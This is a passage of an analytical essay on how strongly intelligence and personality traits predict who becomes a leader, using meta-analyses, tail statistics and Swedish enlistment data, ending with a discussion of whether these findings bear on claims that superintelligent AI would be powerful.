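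The ranking therefore depends on whether the correction is justified. In 2022, Paul Sackett and colleagues challenged this kind of correction in research on hiring. Many of the studies had tested current employees who were hired without using that test. Sackett and colleagues argued that such employees' scores usually vary almost as much as applicants' scores, so earlier analysts had corrected far too much. Their revision lowered the estimated correlation between ability tests and job performance from .51 to .31.

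In-Sue Oh, Huy Le and Philip Roth replied in 2023 that leaving out the correction can be just as misleading. Employers who never used the test may still have selected people by education or interviews, which are both related to ability, and this indirectly narrows the range of scores.

The dispute applies only partly to leadership. Hiring researchers want to know how well a test would work among applicants, while a claim about who becomes a leader in society is about the whole population. Some correction is therefore reasonable for samples of students and officers, whose intelligence varies less than the population's, but how much is less certain. If the analysts borrowed an estimate that exaggerates this difference, as Sackett and colleagues think happened in hiring research, the true figure for intelligence lies between the uncorrected and corrected ones, and extraversion keeps a small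 lead.

A fair comparison would also correct extraversion for any narrowing of its range. Shy people may avoid studies that involve group discussions, even though universities don't admit students for being outgoing. If the standard deviation of extraversion were 10% smaller in the samples than in the population, the correction would raise its correlation with leadership from .31 to .34 and restore part of its lead over intelligence.

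The raw correlations of .22 and .17 are the better guide to who will lead a particular seminar or platoon.

### Missing, old and inconsistent studies

In the 2004 meta-analysis, the corrected correlation between intelligence and leadership was .31 in published work and .23 in unpublished work. Journals may have rejected weak results, or the published studies may have used more accurate tests. The gap of .08 is as large as extraversion's lead over intelligence at a reliability of .60. If the extraversion estimate relied much more on published work than the intelligence estimate did, that alone could explain much of the lead.

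DeRue and colleagues calculated how many additional studies finding no effect it would take to overturn their findings. For the links between traits and effectiveness, the average was 145. This makes it more likely that the relationships exist, but it doesn't establish how they rank, since far fewer missing studies could reduce .31 to .25.

Many of the original studies are also decades old, and researchers have since updated only the estimates for the Big Five. Comparing a new personality estimate with the 2004 intelligence estimate would mix differences between the traits with differences between older and newer studies.

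Studies that measure both traits in the same people avoid most of these problems. Prüfer's are among the best, because the raters, the tasks and the measure of leadership were the same for both traits. Her participants were students, so range restriction is likely. But correcting for it to the same degree as in the 2004 analysis would raise the correlation for intelligence only from .18 to .23, which is still below the .31 for extraversion. Unequal corrections therefore don't explain why extraversion was more strongly correlated with leadership ratings in her studies.

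Averages also hide large differences between settings. Mitchell and colleagues note that studies of extraversion and emergence have produced inconsistent results, even though meta-analyses make extraversion look like one of the most reliable predictors. The 80% credibility interval for intelligence runs from .05 to .48, which implies that its true correlations have a standard deviation of about .17. If the correlations for extraversion vary as much, independently of those for intelligence, and are .08 higher on average, then intelligence would be the better predictor in more than a third of settings. The average gap of .08 is unlikely to be due to chance, because each estimate draws on so many samples, but it is a poor guide to which trait matters more in a particular army or company.

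### Correlation and cause

Even after these corrections, a correlation does not establish a causal effect. Amari lists several ways a correlation can mislead about causes, and they do not all apply equally to intelligence and extraversion.

Leading may itself make people slightly more outgoing, but it is much less likely to raise their intelligence test scores. If it does make them more outgoing, extraversion would look a little more influential than it is.

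Another is common-method bias, which arises when the same person supplies both measures. People who think highly of themselves can raise their scores on a personality questionnaire but not on an intelligence test. If their opinion of themselves also counts towards the leadership rating, as it did in Prüfer's studies but not in the 2002 meta-analysis, the correlation with extraversion will be too high.

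Unmeasured causes of both the trait and the outcome (omitted variables), such as a well-off upbringing, are probably a bigger problem for intelligence than for personality. Upbringing could also affect extraversion, but there is more reason to expect schooling to improve test scores than to make people sociable.

Amari considers correlations with stable traits somewhat better evidence of causation than most correlations in leadership research, because fewer omitted variables are likely to affect both the trait and leadership. They are still much weaker evidence than an experiment. Researchers can't randomly assign intelligence or personality, but they can assign some of the behaviour that goes with a trait. Amari mentions an experiment by Spark and colleagues (2021) that manipulated how extraverted people acted and measured leader emergence.

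An equivalent experiment for intelligence would have to give some members an advantage in solving the problem. Researchers could secretly show randomly chosen members how to work out the answer, ask other randomly chosen members to act more outgoing, and see which of them the group treated as leaders. This would compare being right with being outgoing in the same groups, using the same ratings. The result would still depend on how much help the researchers gave and how outgoing they asked people to be, so they would have to match both to the differences found in ordinary groups.

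## What a modest correlation implies at the extreme

A correlation summarises a whole sample, and most people in a sample are fairly close to average, but presidents and chief executives are at the extreme of leadership. The corrected estimate of the correlation between tested intelligence and leader emergence is .25. If intelligence and leadership jointly follow normal curves, simple arithmetic gives its implications for people at that extreme, but the answer looks very different depending on whether one starts with the leaders or with the highly intelligent.

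### Down from the top and up from ability

On a normal curve, the highest one in a thousand people average 3.37 standard deviations above the mean. If they are the top one in a thousand on leadership, their average on intelligence is only a quarter as far up:

.25 × 3.37 = 0.84

These outstanding leaders would have an average IQ of about 113, or 110 using the raw correlation of .19. Their IQs would vary almost as much as everyone else's, with a standard deviation of 14.6 points instead of 15. About one in five would have a below-average IQ, and only 1.3% would have an IQ above 145.

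Someone with an IQ of 160 is 4 standard deviations above the mean in intelligence. The same multiplication puts that person's expected leadership 1 standard deviation above average. People with the same IQ vary around their expected leadership with a standard deviation of √(1 − .25²), or 0.97. The top 1% in leadership starts 2.33 standard deviations above average, so someone with an IQ of 160 has to score 1.33 above their expected level to reach it, and about 8.5% do. Someone of average intelligence has to score 2.33 above theirs, and only 0.8% do.

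| IQ | Chance of being in the top 1% of leaders | Chance of being in the top 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.8% | 0.07% |
| 115 | 1.6% | 0.17% |
| 130 | 3.0% | 0.37% |
| 145 | 5.2% | 0.8% |
| 160 | 8.5% | 1.5% |

An IQ of 160 multiplies the chance of reaching the top 1% by about 10, and the chance of reaching the top 0.1% by about 22. The relative advantage grows as the position becomes more exclusive, although the chance of reaching it stays small.

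Both results can be true at once, as the example of a city of a million people shows. About 32 residents have IQs above 160, and about three of them are among the city's top 10,000 leaders. Nearly half a million residents have IQs between 90 and 110. On average, each is less than a tenth as likely as one of the 32 to be among those leaders, but there are so many of them that they make up more than 4,000 of the 10,000. The city's best leader has an expected IQ of about 118, and its most intelligent resident would typically rank in the top 11% as a leader. These estimates are based on a single ranking of leaders, decided once, whereas companies promote people in several rounds.

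### Why the tails come apart

In sport, too, the person with the most of a useful trait is seldom the best performer. *Why the tails come apart*, a 2014 essay by Gregory Lewis, gives examples. NBA basketball players average about 6 feet 7 inches, yet thousands of taller American men do not play in the league, and the tennis players with the fastest recorded serves were not the best players of their time. *The Tails Coming Apart As Metaphor For Life*, by Scott Alexander, includes a graph in which grip strength and arm strength are strongly correlated, but a couple of people have a stronger grip than the man with the strongest arm.

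Hidden costs may explain some of these examples. Very tall players, for instance, may be less agile. Lewis thinks such costs are common but doubts that every case has one, and shows that the pattern would appear without any. In the essay's toy model, wealth is the sum of intelligence and conscientiousness, which are unrelated and equally important. If intelligence follows a normal curve, there are about 330 people who are 3 standard deviations above average for every 10 who are 4 above. The most conscientious of the 10 will be about 1.5 standard deviations above average on that trait, for a total of 5.5. The most conscientious of the 330 will be about 2.9 above, for a total of 5.9. The richest person therefore usually comes from the larger, slightly less intelligent group, even though extra intelligence always adds to wealth.

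A graph with intelligence on the horizontal axis and leadership on the vertical axis, both in standard deviations, shows the same thing. Each person is a point, and the points form a tilted oval cloud. At the oval's rightmost point, where intelligence is highest, the height above the centre is the distance to the right multiplied by the correlation. With a correlation of .25, an oval that extends 4 units to the right is 1 unit up at that point. Its highest point, where leadership is highest, is 4 units up and 1 to the right. The two points meet only if the correlation is 1 and the oval collapses into a line.

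Lewis also draws the two variables as arrows, with the correlation equal to the cosine of the angle between them. (Lewis mistakenly writes "squared correlation" in the essay.) A correlation of .5 corresponds to an angle of 60 degrees, and .25 to about 75 degrees, not far from the 90 degrees that would mean no correlation.

The larger the group, the less likely it is that its most intelligent member is also its top leader. In simulations with a correlation of .25, this happens about 18% of the time in a group of ten and about 11% in a group of twenty. The correlation would have to be about .78 for the chance to reach 50% in a group of ten, and about .91 in a group of a hundred. We therefore learn almost nothing about whether intelligence matters from finding that a country's leader is not its most intelligent citizen. But someone guessing a group's leader from test scores alone should still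 pick the highest scorer, since in a group of ten that guess is right 18% of the time, compared with 10% for a random guess.

*On extremes for Gaussian subordination* (2025) states the general rule. Two quantities are extremally independent if, as the bar for counting as extreme rises, the proportion of people extreme on one who are also extreme on the other shrinks towards zero. This is true of any two quantities that jointly follow normal curves, unless they are perfectly correlated. With a correlation of .25, the proportions are:

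| Group of leaders | Share who are equally exceptional in intelligence | Share if the two were unrelated |
|---|---|---|
| Top 10% | 19% | 10% |
| Top 1% | 4.4% | 1% |
| Top 0.1% | 1.0% | 0.1% |

The overlap shrinks from row to row, but its ratio to what chance would produce rises from about two to about ten, so "independent" is a misleading word for it.

The 2025 paper proves that the extremes stay independent however one transforms the two quantities, so measuring leadership on another scale, such as the number of followers, would not change this result.

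The highest values of intelligence and power can coincide if the two do not follow a joint normal distribution. Naveau and Segers (2024), in *Multivariate extreme value theory*, describe models in which one common factor drives all the largest values, as when a very wet winter floods every river in a region. If a few families could buy both outstanding schooling and a path into high office, the most intelligent people and the most powerful ones would overlap more than the table suggests, even with an overall correlation of .25. The small groups in most leadership studies contain too few extreme people to show whether this happens.

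### Good at many things and best at few

If leadership depended entirely on sixteen unrelated traits, each correlated with it at .25, people in the top 0.1% for leadership would average 0.84 standard deviations above the mean on each trait, which is higher than about 80% of people. A typical member of this group would be in the top 1% on just one trait and below average on three. Most would not be in the top 0.1% on any trait.

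Selection also distorts comparisons among the people selected. A reader of Lewis's essay pointed out that verbal and math SAT scores are positively correlated overall but negatively correlated within a given school, because schools tend to admit students with similar totals. Leaders could show the same pattern. If leadership depended equally on intelligence and charm, and the two were unrelated in the population, they would correlate at about −.87 among the top one in a thousand leaders. Because a leader who lacked both would never have become famous, anyone who studied only famous leaders might wrongly conclude that brilliance makes people charmless.

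The correlation between intelligence and leadership is also weaker within this elite. If it is .25 in the whole population, it is only about .07 among the top one in a thousand leaders, because they differ so little in how well they lead.

### A small correlation can come with a large effect

A correlation depends on how much people differ, as well as on how much a trait does. In symbols,

r = b × (spread of the trait / spread of the outcome)

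where b is the slope, the change in the outcome for each extra unit of the trait, and the spreads are standard deviations.

A hypothetical café pays £20 an hour plus tips. Its staff work about 40 hours a week, with a standard deviation of 1 hour, and their weekly tips have a standard deviation of £80. Hours and pay correlate at only .24, so hours explain about 6% of the variance in pay. In a second café with the same wage and tips, hours have a standard deviation of 10, so the correlation is .93 and hours explain 86% of the variance. If tips in the second café varied ten times as much, the correlation would fall back to .24. An extra hour adds £20 to pay in every case. The manager of the first café would therefore be wrong to tell someone who wants to work 20 extra hours that hours make little difference to pay, because those hours would add £400.

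The correlation of .25 for intelligence could be small because intelligence has little effect on who leads. It could also be small despite a considerable effect, if people in the same group are too similar in intelligence or vary too much in luck, looks and confidence for the effect to show. Correcting for range restriction deals with only part of this problem, because the general population may itself have a narrow range compared with some other standard. The correlation also gives the slope only in standard deviations, and a standard deviation in intelligence could be a large or small difference in problem-solving ability.

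### Traits that multiply

All the calculations so far assume that the effects of traits add together. Judge, Colbert and Ilies suggested in their 2004 meta-analysis that they might multiply instead, so that a person with none of one essential trait could not make up for it with another. Zaccaro thinks this is likely.

Suppose leadership equals intelligence times social skill, each scored from 1 to 10. Raising intelligence from 4 to 8 adds 40 points for someone with a social skill of 10, but only 4 points for someone with a social skill of 1. Extra intelligence would then help a few people a great deal and many others hardly at all.

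Multiplying the traits instead of adding them makes little difference to who ranks highest, however. The logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms, so multiplying the traits ranks people in the same order as adding their logarithms. If those logarithms follow normal curves, the chances in the first table still apply. But each step up in intelligence now multiplies leadership by a constant factor, so the best leaders are much further ahead of the rest.

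This also weakens the correlation a researcher would see. If the logarithm of leadership has a standard deviation of 1 and correlates with intelligence at .25, leadership itself correlates with intelligence at only .19.

There is little evidence that the effects of these traits multiply rather than add. In *A new approach to the study of emergent leadership* (1995), a Virginia Tech thesis, people high in intelligence, dominance and general self-efficacy (confidence in their ability to cope) emerged as leaders more often than everyone else, and people low in all three emerged less often than everyone else. We would expect the same results if the effects only added. To show that they multiply, a study would have to find that intelligence raises confident, dominant people's chances of becoming leaders by more than adding the separate effects can explain.

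### Thresholds and curves that bend

Intelligence may also help only up to a point. Suppose people of below-average intelligence are equally disadvantaged, but an IQ of 160 is no more helpful than one of 105. If average leadership differs by about 0.6 standard deviations between people below and above average intelligence, the overall correlation can still be .25. Someone with an IQ of 160 would then have a 1.7% chance of reaching the top 1% of leaders, like anyone else above average, instead of the 8.5% chance implied by a straight-line relationship.

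Dean Keith Simonton proposed gentler curves in 1985. In the simplest, people follow whoever is better at solving problems than they are, so a person's influence depends on the share of the group they can outthink. Moving from an IQ of 100 to 115 raises that share from 50% to 84%, and moving from 115 to 130 raises it to 98%. Above 130, a higher IQ adds almost no influence because there is hardly anyone left to outthink.

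Simonton then added two complications. People more than a standard deviation below the leader may not understand the leader's ideas, and people above the leader may criticise them. If x is the leader's distance above the group's average in standard deviations, the leader's support is the share of people between x − 1 and x, minus the share above x. It peaks where the height of the normal curve at x − 1 is twice its height at x, which gives

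x = 1/2 + ln 2 = 1.19

The ideal leader's IQ is thus about 18 points above the group's average, so it is higher in a cleverer group. *Can Super Smart Leaders Suffer From Too Much of a Good Thing?* (Antonakis, House and Simonton, 2017) tested the prediction on 171 mid-level managers and found that colleagues' ratings of their leadership peaked at an IQ of about 120, though the ratings do not measure what the managers achieved.

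We can't distinguish these shapes from the overall correlation, because so few people are at the extreme. Only one person in 740 has an IQ above 145. Even if everyone above that level gained an extra 2 standard deviations of leadership, the correlation would rise only from .25 to about .26. A penalty of the same size would lower it to .24. The table compares five possible relationships, including one in which leadership rises with the share of people someone can outthink.

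| Relationship between intelligence and leadership | Overall correlation | Chance of being in the top 1% of leaders at 4 standard deviations | The same at 20 standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | .25 | 8.5% | 99.7% |
| Rises with the share of people outthought | .25 | 2.6% | 2.6% |
| One step, at average intelligence | .25 | 1.7% | 1.7% |
| Straight line, with a bonus above IQ 145 | .26 | about 75% | almost 100% |
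| Straight line, with a penalty above IQ 145 | .24 | 0.03% | about 76% |

The bonus and the penalty, which no one has proposed as theories, show how little a pooled correlation limits what can happen to exceptional people. With almost the same correlation, someone with an IQ of 160 could have almost no chance of reaching the top 1% or a three-in-four chance.

### Twenty standard deviations up

The last column of the table extends each relationship far beyond the human range. If the relationship stays linear, someone 20 standard deviations above the mean in intelligence is expected to be 5 above the mean in leadership. That person would have a 99.7% chance of being in the top 1% in leadership and about a 60% chance of being in the top one in a million. A correlation that looks weak among ordinary people therefore implies that a large enough advantage in intelligence makes high leadership nearly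 certain.

With the same correlation, even the highest human intelligence would not make someone nearly certain to be a top leader. The most intelligent of 8 billion people would be about 6.4 standard deviations above the mean, if the normal curve holds that far out, and would have only a 23% chance of being in the top 1% of leaders. The chance does not reach 50% until 9.3 standard deviations above the mean.

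No human data can show whether the line continues that far. If the 40,652 people in the 2004 meta-analysis had been a random sample of the population, about 55 would have had IQs above 145 and only one or two above 160. They were spread over 151 samples, so most samples would have had nobody above 145. Intelligence tests also have ceilings, as Lewis notes, and cannot distinguish between people who answer nearly everything correctly.

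The IQ scale stops making sense that far above the mean. An IQ is a rank within the population, which test designers convert to a position on a normal curve. A score of 130 means doing better than about 98% of people. By the same conversion, 20 standard deviations is an IQ of 400 and a rank of one in about 10⁸⁸, but only about 10¹¹ people have ever lived. An IQ of 400 therefore does not correspond to any known amount of ability, and a claim about such minds would need another measure of intelligence.

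In the first café, where hours have a standard deviation of 1, a person who works 20 extra hours is 20 standard deviations above the mean. The straight line predicts £400 more in wages, which is right because the café pays by the hour. But nobody could have learned that from the payroll alone, because the staff all work about 40 hours, and their records would look the same if the café sent people home after 50 hours or paid double for overtime.

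## From discussion groups to companies and governments

In most studies of leader emergence, strangers talk for an hour or less. A career takes decades, and the people who decide who rises in a company or a party usually know something about the candidates. The studies could therefore understate the importance of intelligence, which may matter more once others have seen its results, or overstate it, since intelligence may matter less when money and family also influence who rises.

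### What changes outside the laboratory

Intelligent and conscientious people should be more likely to become leaders in groups that work together for several years, because colleagues learn whose plans succeed. Extraversion and dominance should then matter less, which is consistent with the weaker correlations for extraversion outside student samples. However, groups may be slow to revise first impressions, as Paunova argued, and the extraverts Landis and colleagues studied replaced the followers they lost with new ones.

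Intelligence and conscientiousness should also count for more when people choosing a leader know how the candidates have performed, provided that the record reflects what each candidate did. A sales manager's figures depend partly on the district, and the experiments that Moody pooled show that people readily credit leaders with results they did not cause. A record helps the most able candidates less when more of it is due to luck.

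Higher stakes could strengthen or weaken the link between intelligence and leadership. A board that might lose a fortune has good reason to check candidates' abilities carefully. But followers seem to prefer dominant leaders when under threat, and in the 2004 meta-analysis intelligence had practically no correlation with leadership among leaders under severe stress. A more valuable position also attracts people who badly want it, which should make ambition matter more.

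The effect of formal rules depends on what they test. An entrance examination or a required degree makes intelligence more important in the population as a whole, but less important among those who qualify, whose intelligence varies less. Interviews probably favour extraverts, because an interview is a short conversation with strangers. Promotion by seniority makes traits other than patience matter less, since candidates have to wait their turn.

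Where candidates must fund their own campaigns, intelligence and personality should both be weaker predictors of who becomes a leader, because able people without money never run. Intelligent people may earn more, which would restore some of intelligence's predictive power. *Who Becomes a Politician?* (Dal Bó, Finan and colleagues, 2017) studied Sweden, where candidates' own money hardly matters. The vast majority of candidates' personal campaigns in municipal elections there cost less than $600, and the party or outside donors usually pay. The paper's findings may not apply where a candidate needs millions.

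Parties can make ability more important, because their members have watched candidates argue and work long before voters see them on a ballot. Dal Bó and colleagues found that the candidates whom Swedish parties put at the top of their local lists scored higher on average for intelligence and leadership than those further down. The difference appeared to be larger where elections were close. A party with a safe majority risks less by rewarding loyalty, which should help agreeable and well-connected candidates.

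Every trait should matter less when leadership is inherited, because an owner's child competes with few other people. In *Are CEOs born leaders?*, Adams, Keloharju and Knüpfer matched the careers of 1.3 million Swedish men with their scores on tests that the military gave nearly every man in the country at 18. Heirs who ran family firms had scored about 0.3 standard deviations lower in intelligence than the chief executives of firms that no family controlled, but still about 0.3 above the average man. Founders had scored about the same as heirs, perhaps because nobody selects a founder either.

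### Ten rounds instead of one

A discussion group chooses a leader once, but a career involves repeated selection. For example, 72% of the people elected to the Swedish parliament in 2010 had also won a seat on a municipal council at some point. Repeated selection can turn a weak correlation between a trait and leadership into a strong one.

Suppose that a person's standing is the sum of ten rounds, and that the score in each round is

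score = .25 × intelligence + luck

with intelligence and the score both in standard deviations. Luck then has a variance of 1 − .25², or .9375. If everyone's luck is new in every round, the total is 2.5 × intelligence plus ten separate pieces of luck, whose variances add up to 9.375. The variance of the total is 2.5² + 9.375 = 15.625, so the correlation between intelligence and the total is

2.5 / √15.625 = .63

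Good and bad luck partly cancel out over ten rounds, while intelligence pushes in the same direction every time.

The result is very different if much of this "luck" is really something else about the person. Let half of the remaining variance in each round come from a stable trait, such as extraversion, that is unrelated to intelligence. The trait also pushes in the same direction every time, so ten rounds multiply its variance by 100, from .469 to 46.9. The luck that is left adds only 4.7. The correlation between intelligence and the total is now

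2.5 / √(6.25 + 46.9 + 4.7) = .33

and the stable trait correlates with the total at .90. Extraversion alone could not have so large an effect, because the trait in this example correlates with each round at .68, about twice the figure for extraversion. It has to stand for everything lasting about a person apart from intelligence, including looks, accent and family name.

How much repetition helps therefore depends on how similar a person's standing is from one round to the next. If n is the number of rounds, r the correlation between intelligence and a single round, and s the correlation between any two rounds, then

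correlation with the total = r × √(n / (1 + (n − 1) × s))

The table uses r = .25. The values of s in its last three rows come from the stability studies described earlier, on women's leadership activities (.20) and Barnlund's rotating groups (.49 and .82).

| Correlation between any two rounds | Intelligence and standing after ten rounds | After a very large number of rounds |
|---|---|---|
| .06 (only intelligence is stable) | .63 | 1.00 |
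| .20 | .47 | .56 |
| .49 | .34 | .36 |
| .82 | .27 | .28 |

In this model, repetition multiplies every trait's correlation by the same factor, so it cannot make intelligence a stronger predictor than extraversion. That could happen only if later rounds tested something different from earlier ones, such as judgement instead of manner.

Careers also eliminate people, which a sum of scores doesn't account for. Suppose that only those who score above the population average in a round go on to the next. If luck is new each time, about one person in 264 passes all ten rounds, and these people have an average IQ of 122. The winners of an equally selective single contest would average 111. With the stable trait included, about one in ten people passes every round. Their average IQ is 108, compared with 107 for an equally selective single contest, so the extra rounds barely raise it.

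### Following people for decades

*Childhood General Cognitive Ability Predicts Leadership Role Occupancy* (Daly, Egan and O'Reilly, 2015) used data on about 17,000 working people from two representative groups of British children, born in 1958 and 1970. The children took tests of verbal skill and reasoning at 10 or 11. Researchers then asked them, roughly every ten years from their 20s onwards, whether they managed other people at work, and whether they supervised more or fewer than 25 (design described in the Association for Psychological Science's *Can Leadership Potential be Predicted at Age 10?*).

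On average, a child who scored one standard deviation higher was 6.2 percentage points more likely to hold a leadership role as an adult. In the group born in 1970, 37.3% of those one standard deviation above average held such roles, compared with 25.4% of those one standard deviation below. In the older group, the figures were 27.8% and 15.1%. Children with higher scores also went on to supervise more people.

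If people become managers when they pass some point on a normally distributed scale of leadership, these percentages correspond to correlations of about .17 for the group born in 1970 and .22 for the group born in 1958. The raw average correlation between tested intelligence and leader emergence, .19, falls between the two. Studies of hour-long discussions thus seem to give a roughly accurate estimate of how well intelligence predicts who will manage others, even though these children took their tests decades before some of them became managers. But the study set a low bar for leadership, counting supermarket shift supervisors as well as managing directors.

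Education explained part of the link. Able children stayed in education longer, and people with more education were more likely to become managers. Some of the influence of intelligence may therefore depend on employers' use of qualifications, which strangers in a discussion group do not ask for. Sex also mattered, with about half of the men but only around 30% of the women being managers by the age of 50. This gap of about 20 points is larger than the 12 or 13 points between people whose childhood scores were two standard deviations apart.

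The most detailed evidence on personality comes from a multinational wholesale company. In *Longitudinal Effects of Employees’ Big Five Personality Traits on Internal Promotions*, Kordsmeyer, Speer and colleagues (2024) studied 1,774 employees who had filled in a Big Five questionnaire, of whom 343 were later promoted. They did not measure intelligence. The table gives raw correlations with promotion for three of the broad traits and two narrower ones, taking charge (part of extraversion) and drive (a craving for achievement, part of conscientiousness).

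| Trait | Promotion between non-managerial jobs | Promotion to first-level manager | Promotion to senior manager |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extraversion | .07 | −.06 | −.01 |
| Taking charge | .22 | .13 | .03 |
| Conscientiousness | .10 | .08 | .06 |
| Drive | .16 | .16 | .07 |
| Neuroticism | −.11 | −.15 | −.02 |

Extraversion as a whole barely predicted who would rise. Assertive employees were more likely to win the lower promotions, but among people who were similar in the other parts of extraversion, the more enthusiastic were less likely to win either kind of lower promotion. Companies may value assertiveness in managers but not enthusiasm.

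Every correlation was weak for promotions to senior manager. Kordsmeyer and colleagues suggest that skills, experience and cognitive ability may matter more at that level. Range restriction among people who are already managers could also explain the weak correlations. Managers often asked employees to fill in the questionnaire as part of talent programmes, so employees who were not promoted may have resembled those who were.

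Promotion is a yes-or-no outcome, which also lowers the correlations. On an underlying scale like the one used above for the British data, the .13 for taking charge would be about .18, still lower than the raw correlation of .24 between dominance and leadership in the 2002 meta-analysis. Several of the links disappeared once the analysis controlled for age, gender and region.

Other studies have found a larger role for extraversion. Kordsmeyer and colleagues cite a 2005 meta-analysis in which extraversion correlated .18 with promotion, though from only four or five samples. They also cite Spark and colleagues (2022), who found that extraversion, openness and conscientiousness predicted promotion into leadership roles in two samples totaling 12,765 people. Data from one wholesaler aren't enough to establish how much extraversion matters for promotion, but no result in this research on promotions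 is close to the corrected correlation of .40 for extraversion among students.

### When the army chooses

Swedish conscripts needed a minimum score on the enlistment intelligence test to train as squad or platoon officers. Men just above and just below the minimum had almost the same ability, so Grönqvist and Lindqvist (2016) could compare them to estimate the effect of the training itself. According to *Views on an officer career*, training as a platoon officer raised the probability of becoming a manager by 75%. If 8% of these men would have become managers without the training, roughly the share of Swedish men in managerial jobs, 14% would have done so with it.

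This effect comes from training and experience. Men who just reached the minimum score were not noticeably cleverer than men who missed it by one point, but they could enter training that later helped them in their civilian careers. Some of the correlation between intelligence and leadership among Swedish men may therefore come from the army's rule, and the correlation might be weaker in a country without such a rule.

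In a Norwegian selection programme, selection officers rated 901 candidates for military officer schools in an interview and in a field exercise that simulated war. *Candidate Personality Traits Associated with Ratings in a Military Officer Selection Setting* reports that personality had only small effects on the ratings once the analysis controlled for sex, age and mental ability. The raters were judging candidates against a set list of competencies, which gave lively candidates less room to impress than they would have in a leaderless discussion. Applicants may also have fairly similar personalities.

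### Sweden's executives and politicians

The Swedish enlistment tests also show how the country's top leaders compared with other men at 18. Adams and colleagues found that the median chief executive of a large company, with assets of at least $1.3 billion, scored above 83% of men in intelligence. He scored above 92% in psychologists' ratings of qualities such as persistence, initiative and emotional stability, and was taller than 74%. Among men with a better combination of these traits than his, more than 100 times as many held lower managerial jobs as ran large companies. Dal Bó and colleagues found that male mayors scored 0.68 standard deviations above average in intelligence, and male members of parliament 0.84. Family background explains only part of this, since local councillors' lead over their brothers was 70% as large as their lead over the population. Doctors scored higher in intelligence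 than the politicians or the heads of large companies, but the psychologists rated those executives much higher than doctors.

These scores are consistent with a modest correlation between intelligence and leadership. The 148 heads of large companies were about one in 8,600 of the men tested. If all the men were ranked on leadership and these 148 came top, they would average 3.9 standard deviations above the mean in leadership. They averaged 1.04 above the mean in intelligence, which implies a correlation of 1.04/3.9, or .27. The same calculation gives .33 for the psychologists' ratings and about .20 for the intelligence of members of parliament.

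If repeated selection had raised the correlation to .63, the heads of large companies would have had an average IQ of about 137. Their actual average was equivalent to about 116. Swedish careers therefore look much more like the version of the ten rounds in which other stable characteristics accumulate alongside intelligence. The comparison is rough because there is no single ranking of leaders. Many of the most intelligent men became doctors or engineers and never competed to run a company, which would make intelligence look less useful than it is to those who do compete.

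### Holding office and having power

All of these studies record who held a position, but a position may bring little control over events. According to Dal Bó and colleagues, Swedes commonly regard a mayor as more influential than an ordinary member of parliament. Municipalities run schools and elderly care and spend about a quarter of the country's GDP. Yet members of parliament had higher intelligence scores than mayors. At this step, then, intelligence rises with the level of government but falls with perceived influence.

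Adams and colleagues tested whether the traits measured at 18 predicted how chief executives ran their companies. They studied nearly 1,700 who had each run at least two companies, and estimated each one's personal effect on matters such as investment, debt and acquisitions. The traits, together with the year of the test, explained at most about 3% of the variation in these effects. More intelligent executives borrowed somewhat more and bought slightly more companies. Their firms had slightly lower operating returns, possibly because struggling firms look for more intelligent bosses. Intelligence evidently predicted who became a chief executive better than it predicted what he did with the company.

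People can also shape events without holding any office. A finance minister may announce a tax that an adviser designed. Edward Jenner was a country doctor when he developed the smallpox vaccine, which has affected more lives than most governments have. In Sweden, doctors and academic economists scored higher on the enlistment test than mayors and members of parliament, so many able people do work in which they can have influence without high rank.

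The literature on leader emergence measures none of this. Anderson and colleagues' study of power at work came closest, but it covered only power within an organisation. The finance minister would probably count as a leader in both a discussion group's ratings and the British surveys, but the adviser who designed the tax probably would not.

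## Whether these findings count against the claim that intelligence confers power

People often appeal to facts about human leaders when they argue about artificial intelligence (AI). Some researchers expect a machine far more intelligent than any person to be far more powerful too, and sceptics answer that the cleverest people seldom run anything. Written out in full, the sceptical argument has four premises:

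1. Among people, intelligence predicts leadership only modestly.
2. Leadership is a fair measure of power.
3. The correlation shows how much intelligence contributes to power.
4. What holds among people also holds for minds far more intelligent than people.

Therefore, much greater intelligence need not bring much greater power.

That conclusion is cautious, and it could be true even if all four premises were false. The stronger claim that much greater intelligence *would not* bring much greater power needs far more support.

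### Who argues this way

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026), in *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power*, points out that "the physicists are not running the world". He suggests that extreme power may be even less correlated with skill at abstract reasoning than with height. He thinks power comes mostly from having the authority and trust to get many people to cooperate. Patel still expects AI to outcompete people, but through automated firms in ordinary competition rather than through a single machine that outthinks everyone.

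The computer scientists Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman made a more detailed case in 2022. They argue in *AI will change the world, but won't take it over* that AI will have a much bigger advantage as an engineer than as a chief executive. Part of their evidence is that companies and countries don't choose "the top individuals in intellectual capacity" as leaders.

David Chapman raises a related doubt in the book *Better without AI*. He complains that people who write about the risks of AI assume "that superintelligence will produce superpowers" and rarely examine how. A reader quotes the passage in the discussion under the online essay *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals*.

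Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, also reject the idea that superintelligence would be "all powerful". They expect AI's capabilities to keep improving quickly, but think the speed of society's transformation will depend more on how fast people and organisations change. They don't mention the intelligence of human leaders, so their view doesn't depend on the sceptical argument's premises.

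### How low the correlation is

Researchers can check Patel's comparison with height for ordinary leaders, but not for presidents and dictators, who are too few and too rarely take intelligence tests. Height and tested intelligence predict who emerges as a leader about equally well, although the heads of large Swedish companies stood out more for intelligence than for height.

Barak and Edelman think AI's main advantage would be processing large amounts of information quickly, a skill that IQ scores roughly measure in people. If that skill were the key to leading companies or countries, they argue, leaders would come from the top 0.1% of scorers. They cite Swedish data from Dal Bó and colleagues, in which the heads of companies with at least 250 employees averaged about 0.85 standard deviations above the mean, while doctors averaged about 1.2 but earned a third as much.

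Hardly any trait is correlated with leadership strongly enough for top leaders to average 3 standard deviations above the mean on it. On a scale of leadership, the 148 men who ran Sweden's largest companies would average about 3.9 standard deviations above the mean. For them to average 3 on intelligence, intelligence and leadership would have to correlate at 3/3.9, or .77, which is higher than the correlation for any trait in this literature. Their actual scores imply a correlation of .27. At that level, about 1.7% of them, or two or three men, would come from the top 0.1% in intelligence, which is 17 times the share expected by chance.

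Barak and Edelman consider the objection that companies might do better with cleverer bosses, but find it implausible that companies would pay executives so much and still choose the wrong people. Sweden also had plenty of candidates, with about nine men in the top 0.1% for each of those 148 jobs. But many of these men had probably become doctors or engineers and never applied, and boards may be no better than discussion groups at telling ability from confidence. The pay gap suggests that companies value something besides test scores, but it doesn't show how much a higher score would help someone who already had the other qualities.

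### Power without followers

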